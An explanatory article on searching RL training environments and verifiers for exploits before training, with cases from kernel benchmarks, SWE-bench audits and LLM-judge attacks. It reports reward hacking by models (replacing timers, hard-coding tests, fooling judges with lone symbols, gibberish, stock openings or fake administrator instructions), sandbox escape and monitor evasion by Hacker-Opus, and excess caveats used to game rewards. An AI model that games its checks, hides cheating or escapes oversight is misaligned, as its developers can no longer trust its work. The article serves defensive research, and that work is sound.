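# Searching reinforcement learning environments and verifiers for exploits before training

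## What is an exploit in a training environment, and why look for it before training?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use the method to improve skills such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check answers without a human. If the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, training strengthens that behaviour too. *Advance search* means deliberately looking for such weaknesses in the check before the model trains on the task.

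The *policy* is the model being trained, which chooses outputs or actions. An *environment* consists of a task, the workspace and tools the policy uses to attempt it, and a verifier. The *verifier* is whatever turns an attempt into a numerical reward. A rule-based verifier is ordinary code, such as a set of unit tests, while a model-based verifier uses a language model or a trained classifier to decide the reward.

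In each round of training, the policy makes several separate attempts at a task, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward. In a common family of methods, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the policy to make above-average attempts more probable and below-average attempts less probable. Over many thousands of attempts, whatever behavior earns reward becomes more frequent, and the algorithm has no information about why that behavior was rewarded.

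*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that does not accomplish the intended task, and an *exploit* is one specific way of doing so. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The agent had no notion of what a race was, but its behaviour still counts as reward hacking because the definition does not require the agent to understand the task. Recent models often recognise that an exploit is not what the user intended. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's model o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3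 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

### A clock that always reads zero

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. In each task of KernelBench, a public benchmark, a model gets a reference program and must write a kernel that produces the same output in less time. The verifier checks that the outputs match, then calculates the speed-up by dividing the reference's running time by the kernel's.

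The verifier times a kernel by calling the Python function `time.perf_counter` before and after the kernel runs and subtracting the first reading from the second. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, point out that this function is a regular Python attribute, so a submission can replace it. If the replacement always returns zero, the measured time is also zero, and the verifier reports an infinite speed-up for an unoptimised kernel.

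How much reward this earns depends on the formula. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, train a kernel-writing model with this one:

reward = C + C × min(T_reference / T_kernel, 3)

C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise, and the two T's are running times. The cap of 3 stops odd timing readings from producing very large rewards. The following example uses a hypothetical group of four attempts at one task, in an environment where a submission can replace the clock.

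| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 0 | −2.25 |
| Copy of the reference, no faster | 2 | −0.25 |
| Honest kernel, twice as fast | 3 | +0.75 |
| Copy of the reference, clock replaced | 4 | +1.75 |

The cap prevents an infinite reward, but the fraudulent attempt still earns the highest reward available. An honest attempt would need a threefold speed-up to match it, and Liu and colleagues note that current models seldom exceed that. They also prefer to compare each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts, partly because this reinforces a rare success more strongly. It also reinforces a rare exploit more strongly, raising the fraudulent attempt's advantage from 1.75 to 2.33.

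Accepting the submission with the replaced clock is a *false positive*, meaning that the verifier accepts a wrong or dishonest attempt. A *false negative* is the rejection of a correct and honest attempt. For example, if an engineer made the verifier reject any submission that mentions Python's time module as a precaution, an honest kernel with a leftover line that logs its running time would receive no reward, and training would discourage it.

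Zhong and colleagues suggest two better repairs. The verifier can check that the timing function is still the original, or it can time the submission from a separate process that the submission cannot modify. Changing an environment or verifier so that known exploits stop earning reward is called *hardening*. Every KernelBench task uses the same evaluation code, so the same replaced clock fakes a speed-up on all of them, and one good repair protects them all. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, adds a test of whether the reported time is physically possible. At its peak rate, Nvidia's H100 chip takes at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format, so a shorter reported time must be wrong. This test catches a clock that always reads zero but could easily miss one that reports half the true time.

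AI agents use this trick and similar ones in practice. Of the kernels they submitted to *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU benchmark, 134 (3.3%) overrode timing functions to report artificially low running times. The benchmark's checks rejected 14.5% of submissions for exploits of all kinds. The largest group had computed in lower numerical precision than the task required and converted the result back, which is less clearly cheating than overriding a timing function. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack on KernelBench as successful only if it reached a twelvefold speed-up, partly to exclude some low-precision submissions that they considered arguably legitimate. Whether a submission is an exploit depends on the intended task, which task descriptions do not always make clear.

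### Repairing afterwards or searching beforehand

Developers usually deal with exploits only after they have been used. On benchmarks, according to Zhong and colleagues, someone discovers an exploit, removes the submission that used it, patches that verifier and moves on. In training, the developer starts the run, notices the cheating, patches the environment and perhaps retrains. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a recent case. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behavior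 began, and changed the environments. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it overhauled them.

In an advance search, before training starts, a human or model tester tries to earn the reward without doing the task. In the timer example, the tester submits a slow kernel with the clock replaced, sees the infinite speed-up, and moves the timing where the submission can't change it before training begins.

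*CUDA-L1* (DeepReinforce, 2025), a paper on training a model to write GPU kernels, argues that exploits cannot be anticipated before training and are discovered only during it. In the paper's own training run, the timing code measured only the GPU's main stream (a queue of work), and the policy learned to open extra streams where its work was not timed. The paper recommends the simple fix of waiting for every stream to finish before recording the end time.

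Their claim is too strong as a general rule. METR's tests give the model no reward for its score, so o3 could not have learned to cheat from them. Yet on a task called "Optimize a Kernel", METR found that o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs, by means such as overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's answer. A developer who had run such a model in the environment before training would have had a fair chance of seeing the trick. METR suspects that o3 learned to cheat in earlier training on similar tasks, so a model used to search for exploits may have learned to find them from exploits that somebody else failed to catch.

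A weaker version of the DeepReinforce claim, that training may well find exploits that no search did, is harder to dismiss. Stanford's lab reports that when it patches known exploits in KernelBench, new ones emerge, and that these are often harder to detect. Whether searching is still worthwhile depends on how bad it is to let training find exploits. The argument that it is bad has three steps: training strengthens an exploit once the policy has found it, the habit can spread beyond the task, and attempts to remove it afterwards may fail.

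### What training does with an exploit

Experiments support the expectation, explained by the table above, that training reinforces an exploit if the policy finds it. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four openly available models at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using programming-contest problems. They had made the environment vulnerable to three exploits, one of which ends the program with the code for "success" before the tests have checked anything. The prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most of the training settings.

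In another arm, the prompt did not mention the exploits, but the models had been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Training cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy never tries, because the exploit never earns a reward, and some exploitable environments do get through training without being exploited.

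If a verifier is only partly fixed, the finished model can also still cheat. AutoTriton, an earlier model that writes kernels, was trained with a rule that gave zero reward to code lacking the marker that declares a kernel in the Triton language. Liu and colleagues tested the released model on KernelBench's first level and still found cheating in about 10% of cases. One typical cheat was to declare a kernel, which satisfies the rule, but never call it.

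### Whether cheating spreads

A policy that learns to replace one clock may become a bad kernel writer, but the larger worry is that it learns something more general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used the company's own production coding environments. According to Golechha and colleagues' summary, models that discovered how to cheat in those environments went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. "Emergent misalignment" means harmful or deceptive conduct that nobody trained for, in situations unlike the training.

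Golechha and colleagues tested whether the result held outside one company's systems. The models consistently learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to broader misalignment. Their best comparison is with models that went through identical training with the exploits disabled. Against that baseline, the larger Olmo model showed a clear rise in a combined misalignment score after learning to cheat from the documents alone. The smaller one reached 12.8%, among the highest scores in the study, but its baseline had also become more misaligned, so it is less certain how much of the score was due to cheating. Most of the increase came from one test, "Frame Colleague", with rates up to 65%. The largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, but its misalignment barely changed. In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement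 learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models.

The most direct evidence on a large commercial model came in August 2026. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, on 80 of its own production environments. For each environment, either monitoring had caught reward hacking in at least one real training run or a quality review had shown that the environment was hackable. Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on real cybersecurity incidents from that summer. A second language model simulated the computer systems, so no action reached a real machine.

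In these simulations, Hacker-Opus tended to break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in) and attack the simulated systems of its developer and of outside parties. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. When Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, none misbehaved to the same degree.

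Anthropic chose these environments because they were hackable, so Hacker-Opus encountered far more exploits than it would have in a normal run. In its ordinary production mix, the company flagged a little over 10% of environments during the April freeze, and that figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks as well as hackable ones. The comparison with the starting checkpoint shows that something in the training changed the model, but it cannot on its own separate the effect of the cheating from that of the additional reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues included their baseline to make that separation. The public models partly fill the gap here, since they had also been through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

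Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, however, in evaluations that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misconduct. This fits a pattern that OpenAI's alignment blog calls reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. This dependence on a grader limits the harm, but it also means that such a model could pass a routine safety test that has no visible grader.

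Anthropic hypothesizes that its failure to eliminate flawed environments contributed to the real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, but it says that cheating in training is not the sole cause. In a later assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic looked for the origin of one of the faults involved, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems under attack were real. It found no single root cause, and the tendency did not increase during reinforcement learning. Together, the studies are good evidence that heavy cheating in training can produce wider misconduct, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of a few overlooked exploits.

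### Whether it comes out again

Instructing a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. METR tested various added instructions on a task where o3 often cheated, running the model 20 times with each. Telling it to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists and having real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

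Further training might do better, but it can also make cheating harder to detect. METR warns that using a second model to catch and penalise cheating also favours cheating that this monitor misses, and it cites evidence that models under strong pressure learn to get around the monitor. Golechha and colleagues came across a similar problem without any monitor. When they added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, models still learned the exploits, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, which would have hidden the cheating from anyone relying on that reasoning to spot it.

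However, a learned tendency to cheat can be removed. Anthropic's February rollback did so, with the loss of three days of training, but it depended on somebody noticing early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not detect the tendency until late in training, when going back would presumably have lost far more work. Anthropic also reports that adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. These results contradict the strongest form of the argument for acting early, which is that a model never loses an exploit once it has learned it.

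When a monitor catches a model cheating, METR prefers to patch the exploit in the scoring function and leave the model unpunished. For the replaced clock, that means moving the timer where the submission can't alter it. A search before training would have led to the same repair before the policy earned any reward from the exploit.

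## How are rule-based verifiers tested for wrong answers they accept?

A rule-based verifier is ordinary code, so a tester can run it on any text without a policy and usually without a GPU. Software engineers often test code by *fuzzing*, which means generating many deliberately awkward inputs and seeing how the code handles them. For a verifier, the inputs are attempts at a task, such as an answer with the right number in the wrong place, or a program that prints the expected output without computing it.

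In *differential testing*, the tester runs a lax verifier and a strict one on the same inputs and inspects the cases where they disagree. This can reveal mistakes that fuzzers would miss, because fuzzers usually look for crashes and a verifier doesn't crash when it rewards a wrong answer.

Suppose the task is to multiply 6 by 7. The lax verifier compares the first number in the output with 42. The strict verifier checks only the number after "Final answer:".

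| Output | First-number rule | Final-answer rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42 looks tempting, but the product is 48. Final answer: 48" | accepts (reads 42) | rejects (reads 48) | no |
| "The product is 42." | accepts (reads 42) | rejects (finds no marker) | yes |
| "6 × 7 = 42. Final answer: 42" | rejects (reads 6) | accepts (reads 42) | yes |

The lax verifier rewards the answer ending in 48 because it mentions the right number in passing, although any reader would take the answer as 48. The lax verifier also accepts "The product is 42." and the strict one rejects it, but here the strict verifier is wrong, unless the prompt asked for the marker. A person therefore has to review the disagreements before calling them exploits. A wrong answer that both verifiers accept produces no disagreement, so this method misses it.

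Three rates summarise such a test, and each has a different denominator:

- false-positive rate = wrong attempts accepted ÷ all wrong attempts
- false-negative rate = correct attempts rejected ÷ all correct attempts
- exploit-candidate rate = attempts that the lax verifier accepts and the strict one rejects ÷ all attempts

In the table, the first-number rule has a false-positive rate of 1/1 and a false-negative rate of 1/2. The final-answer rule has a false-positive rate of 0/1 and the same false-negative rate. The exploit-candidate rate is 2/3, but only one of the two candidates is a real exploit.

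### Planted bugs

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied both methods to verifiers for maths answers, tool calls and code. A tool call is a model's request to run other software, such as a calendar, written here in JSON, a text format made up of named values. Ray defined seed tasks with reference answers, then generated awkward attempts by category, each labelled as actually correct or incorrect. A deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one checked every attempt. The program logged each verdict, and Ray calculated the rates from the logs alone.

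A hurried programmer might easily write these bugs. The maths verifier takes the first number it finds, doesn't require a marked final answer, ignores contradictory final answers, and accepts values that are only close to the correct one. The JSON verifier checks only that the required keys are present, so it accepts the wrong tool, wrong values, extra fields, duplicate keys, and a JSON object surrounded by other text. The code verifier runs only the visible tests, gives credit for printing the expected text instead of returning it, and sets no time limit.

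Over ten runs with different random samples, the buggy verifiers had average false-positive rates of 0.832 for maths, 0.869 for JSON and 0.557 for code. The strict versions scored zero on all three. The exploit-candidate rate divides by all cases, including correct answers. It was only 0.498 for maths because 80 of the 200 maths cases in each run were correct. The JSON and code cases were all wrong, so their two rates are the same. This also makes the strict verifiers' zeros less impressive, since a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero.

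The rates depend on the fuzzer's mix of cases as well as on the verifier. A fuzzer that generated more of the cases that even the buggy verifier rejects would have produced a lower rate, so a rate of 0.869 does not mean that 87% of a real model's faulty tool calls would pass. The repair sequences, in which Ray added one check at a time and counted how many wrong cases still passed, are more useful to an engineer.

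| Verifier | Check added | Wrong cases still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | none (first number anywhere) | 100 of 120 |
| | marked final answer required | 28 |
| | contradictory final answers rejected | 28 |
| | tight numerical tolerance | 0 |
| JSON | none (required keys only) | 437 of 500 |
| | tool name | 374 |
| | argument values | 187 |
| | no extra fields | 124 |
| | no duplicate keys | 62 |
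| | output must be exactly one JSON object | 0 |
| Code | none (printed text accepted) | 55 of 100 |
| | correct value returned | 26 |
| | hidden tests | 0 |
| | function name | 0 |
| | time limit | 0 |

Requiring a marked final answer removed 72 of the maths verifier's 100 errors, and checking argument values removed 187 of the JSON verifier's 437. Rejecting contradictions removed no errors, but this check was applied after the marker rule, which may already have caught the same cases. The number of errors each check removes depends on the order of the checks, so a zero in this table is a poor reason to leave a check out.

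Ray also measured how many queries a searcher that sees only the reward needs to find an exploit in a fixed pool of answer templates. It found one within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for maths and 98 of 100 for JSON, and within four queries in every trial. Drawing templates at random would do about as well for maths if three-quarters of the maths templates were exploits. The counts therefore reflect how Ray filled the pool more than how hard it is to find a bug in a real verifier.

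In every training run, a simple learning algorithm, rather than a language model, chose among templates and adjusted its choices according to the reward. When the buggy maths verifier supplied the reward, the algorithm's average reward reached 0.972, but the strict verifier accepted only 0.169 of its answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, both figures were 0.906. Because the strict verifier defined which answers were correct, these results would not reveal its mistakes.

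All the tasks were toy problems, such as simple arithmetic and reversing a string, and Ray had inserted the bugs. The results don't show how often verifiers in actual use contain bugs like these, or whether a real policy would produce the outputs that trigger them.

### Verifiers already in use

To get a partial answer to how often real verifiers err, Ray replayed 100 of the maths cases, 60 wrong and 40 correct, through existing software. The open-source library math-verify accepted 10 of the 60 wrong cases and all 40 correct ones. In all ten errors, the right value appeared in the prose but was not marked as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch between two ideas of what counts as an answer. Math-verify's behaviour is hard to call a bug if the task never asked for a marked answer.

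A stricter verifier, built on the algebra package SymPy, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers. It could interpret only 76 of the 100 cases, against 90 for math-verify. It still accepted all 40 correct answers in this small set, but a real policy's outputs are more varied, and a verifier may reject correct answers in formats it cannot read. Ray calls the share of cases that a verifier can interpret its *coverage*, and recommends reporting it next to the false-positive rate, because a verifier can have a low false-positive rate simply by failing to parse wrong answers. In a replay of the JSON cases, the validator jsonschema accepted 0 of 80 wrong calls, but its coverage was also 0 of 80, so it never tested the calls' contents.

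*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured false negatives, the correct answers that strict verifiers reject, with a method that needs no second verifier. The tester rewrites a correct answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop. If the verifier rejects the rewrite, that is a false negative, and nobody has to adjudicate it. To find false positives, the tester instead makes a change that certainly alters the meaning, such as adding one to the answer, and checks whether the verifier accepts it.

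Four maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites, excluding formats outside a verifier's stated scope. Two of the four were settings of math-verify, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Most failures had little to do with mathematics. Under math-verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of failures. For example, it accepted the fraction ½ in standard mathematical notation but rejected it when followed by a full stop.

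Xin also found a false positive that a fuzzer using only small numbers would have missed. One verifier treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, where a difference of one is within the tolerance. The average false-positive rate for such answers was 16.0%, a figure that doesn't show this abrupt change at 10,000.

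Deliberately damaging correct outputs also works for other kinds of task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks in 780 known ways, such as scaling values, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. The graders for 35 tasks accepted nothing clearly wrong. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to results whose key coordinates were no longer numbers. A language model given one or two tries at cheating on these tasks found none of the five faults. Rajan attributes this to attackers looking for shortcuts, whereas corrupting the outputs reveals fields that the graders don't check.

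*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that rules for matching answers mostly fail by rejecting correct ones, whereas test suites for code mostly fail by accepting wrong programs. Model-based verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers. A developer who adds strict rules to a maths verifier as a precaution may well cause it to reject more correct answers. For code, developers need to pay more attention to what the tests leave out.

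### Hidden tests

A policy that can see the tests can pass them by copying the expected outputs into its program. The usual defence is to run hidden tests afterwards, which is differential testing with the visible tests as the lax verifier. In a small case study by Ray, a verifier that used visible tests and accepted printed text passed all 16 wrong programs and the 4 correct ones. When the verifier used hidden tests and checked returned values, it rejected all 16 wrong programs and still passed the 4 correct ones.

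Scores on visible and held-out tests also differ when agents do real programming. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of longer coding projects, strong and weak models alike came close to the maximum on the visible tests. Only the held-out tests separated them, and even the strongest models scored lower there. Some of this gap may come from honest mistakes, such as failing to handle an unusual input. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in small programming tasks, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of cheating.

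In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents difficult contest problems, held back 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), and reviewed suspicious solutions by hand. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, six solutions from Anthropic's Claude Code passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Two were honest attempts, one was a hard-coded cheat, and three relied on heuristics, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed guess for large ones. Three more heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests as well. The hidden tests were a random share of the original set, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. The study tested finished agents, so its figures do not show what a policy would learn if such tests supplied its reward.

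A larger hidden test suite catches more wrong solutions but introduces errors of its own. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes an audit that takes little compute and can be run before training. The developer samples 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and flags any that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. When Zhang then trained a small model using the original tests, 2,821 of the rewarded solutions failed the extra tests, but inspection confirmed only about 48% of these as wrong. A developer who assumed the extra tests were always right would have overstated the original suite's errors about twofold.

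Hidden tests must also stay hidden from the model. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system trained on many open environments, reports that one environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback and another left the correct fix in the project's version history.

When a correct solution exists, testers can compare a submission's behaviour with it directly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch for a bug, and the benchmark checks it using only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed that bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined passing patches from three agents. When Wang and colleagues ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed. They then had a language model write tests designed to behave differently on the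 patch and on the developers' fix. These tests exposed a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. Of the 77 differing patches that the team inspected by hand, 28.6% were certainly wrong.

Rajan found a similar drop from differences to likely errors in data already used to train a coding model. Of 873 patches that passed their tests but were worded differently from the reference fix, 60.7% behaved differently from it on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input described in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, though no human checked its labels. Most of the differences were harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting. The share of disagreements is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors a comparison has found, and the actual share is usually much lower.

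### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Two audits by OpenAI supplied the most widely quoted figures on faulty tests. They mostly found tests that reject correct answers, rather than tests that accept wrong ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a valid solution that names its function differently fails before any test runs. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One description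 covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The tests therefore reject correct work in 75 of the 82 problems, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

This result is almost inevitable because the sample consists of problems that models failed. Overly strict tests cause such failures, whereas models tend to pass problems whose tests are too lax, which keeps those problems out of the sample. The 59.4% therefore cannot be applied to the other 362 problems, and it is very weak evidence of how many of the 500 have tests that would accept a wrong patch.

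OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken. This audit did have a category for tests that let incomplete work pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in it and the engineers 9.4%, the largest difference between the two reviews. On those figures, lax tests were the main problem in about 15% of the tasks the agents judged broken and about 28% of those the engineers judged broken. The other categories were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading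 prompts, which mainly cause correct work to fail.

Scale AI and Reflection AI have since repaired the benchmark, changing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). They classified 403 of those as having faults that make correct solutions fail, and only 34 as having insufficient tests. In one of the 34, a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

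Rajan then tried to cheat on 100 tasks from the repaired version. A language model made one attempt per task without seeing the tests and another after reading them. On 23 tasks, the model wrote a patch that passed the benchmark's tests but failed an additional test that the reference solution passes. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but it consisted of a table of the 16 queries that the tests use.

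## How are model-based verifiers tested for answers that fool them?

A rule-based maths verifier may reject 45° when the reference answer is π/4, although both describe the same angle. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They sampled answers to questions from four maths training sets, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each answer right or wrong, and ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the answers. GPT-4o's labels closely matched those of two human annotators. The answers that the verifiers accepted were almost always correct, but on average the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On general-science questions, they accepted between 35% and 58%. The share also fell when stronger models wrote the answers, so as a policy improves during training, a growing share of its correct answers may go unrewarded.

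Developers use language models as verifiers because they can recognize equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", without a written rule for each conversion. The model receives the reference answer, the policy's answer and usually the question, and states whether the two answers match. Researchers often call such a model a *judge*. A judge is vulnerable because anything in the policy's answer may affect its verdict. It has no written rules that an engineer could check for bugs, so testers have to try answers that might fool it and see which ones it accepts.

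A language model judge can reject more correct answers than a rule-based verifier does. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 maths problems in which a rule-based verifier produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

### A policy that learned to fool its judge

Huang and colleagues got better results by combining rules with a model-based judge. Their hybrid verifier applies the rules first and sends the judge only the answers that the rules reject. They used a small off-the-shelf judge to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. Its average score on six benchmarks reached 57.3, against 55.0 with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. The hybrid offers no protection if the judge is easy to fool, because a nonsensical answer fails the rules and goes to the judge, and the hybrid accepts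 any answer that the judge accepts.

The team then trained the small judge to give better verdicts. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. To check the rewards during training, the team had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades for about 450 steps. Then the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark results collapsed. Even its best checkpoint scored only 55.6. The same divergence appeared with a second maths dataset and with general-science questions, where the policy's best score was slightly below its score before training.

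The policy had learned to answer with either a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long string of gibberish. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with only the bracket. The judge's written reasoning described the bracket as a set containing 0.3 and treated a set with one number as equivalent to that number, so the judge marked the answer correct. The 0.3 came from the reference, which appeared just above the bracket in the judge's prompt. In the published gibberish example, the judge's reasoning only copied the string before the judge marked it equivalent to the reference.

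### Testing a judge with known patterns

After this failure, Huang and colleagues built a set of attacks that a developer could run on any judge before training. The set has 13 patterns, and the team submitted one answer of each pattern for each of 471 maths questions. Some are trivial outputs, such as a single punctuation mark, a thousand random characters or the word "Correct". Others state that the answer is right, sometimes with a fake explanation. Several contain instructions, such as to ignore the judge's prompt, or imitate a message from the system's administrator. The rest use formatting, such as web-page code or unusual characters. None of them answers the question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

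The table sets each judge's accuracy on ordinary answers that the rules had rejected beside its attack success rate, counted per attempt.

| Judge | Correct answers recognised | Acceptances that were right | Average attack success | Most successful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small off-the-shelf judge | 49% | 68% | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| The same judge after the team's training | 62% | 73% | 18.8% | 35.0% |
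| general-verifier | 86% | 90% | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 90% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

General-verifier was the most accurate judge on ordinary answers, but it accepted nearly twenty times as many attacks as xVerify-3B. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose the less robust of the two. The team's own training made its judge both more accurate and easier to fool. Ordinary wrong answers are mostly wrong numbers or formulas, so a judge can learn to reject them without learning to reject a bracket given as an answer.

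xVerify states its verdict directly, while the other judges in the table write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reasoning gives an attack something to steer. When they used xVerify-3B in a training run, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades up to step 550, past the point where their own judge had failed.

The attack rates did not reliably predict whether a policy would exploit a given judge. The off-the-shelf judge accepted 23.6% of the lone symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish, yet the policy trained with it learned to use neither. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit these faults, but the same base model learned both tricks against the retrained judge, which accepted gibberish only half as often. Chance may be a better explanation, since a policy must happen to try an exploit before training can reinforce it. In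 *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repeated one training set-up ten times with different random seeds, and the policy learned to fool the judge on a large scale in only five runs. A single run without exploitation, like the one with xVerify-3B, is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### Blank answers and stock openings

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found the problem through a failed training run, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a far larger model. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and according to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of them became "Thought Process:", which sounds like the start of a solution, with no solution after it.

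The team then tested ten short strings, each submitted as the complete answer. Four were a blank space and punctuation marks, and six were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled each judge, averaged over the ten strings and five sets of questions. It also gives the highest rate for any one string on any one set.

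| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude's rate was highest on MATH, a set of high-school maths problems, when the answer was a single blank space. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

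Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of these strings but only 1.2% of the attacks by Huang and colleagues. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained judges leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess the answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, attributes the errors to judges solving the question themselves instead of grading the answer they receive. That would explain why removing the question helps, but Zhao and colleagues offer their own explanation only as a preliminary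 hypothesis.

Results for Omni-Judge, a model made for grading maths, differ even more. Zhao and colleagues found that a blank space fooled it in 49.4% of cases on MATH. Li and colleagues tried the same ten strings on the same dataset, counting a success if any of the ten worked, and measured 0.01%. A difference in prompts again seems the most likely cause. A developer should therefore test the judge with the exact prompt it will have in training, since published rates for the same model may be far off.

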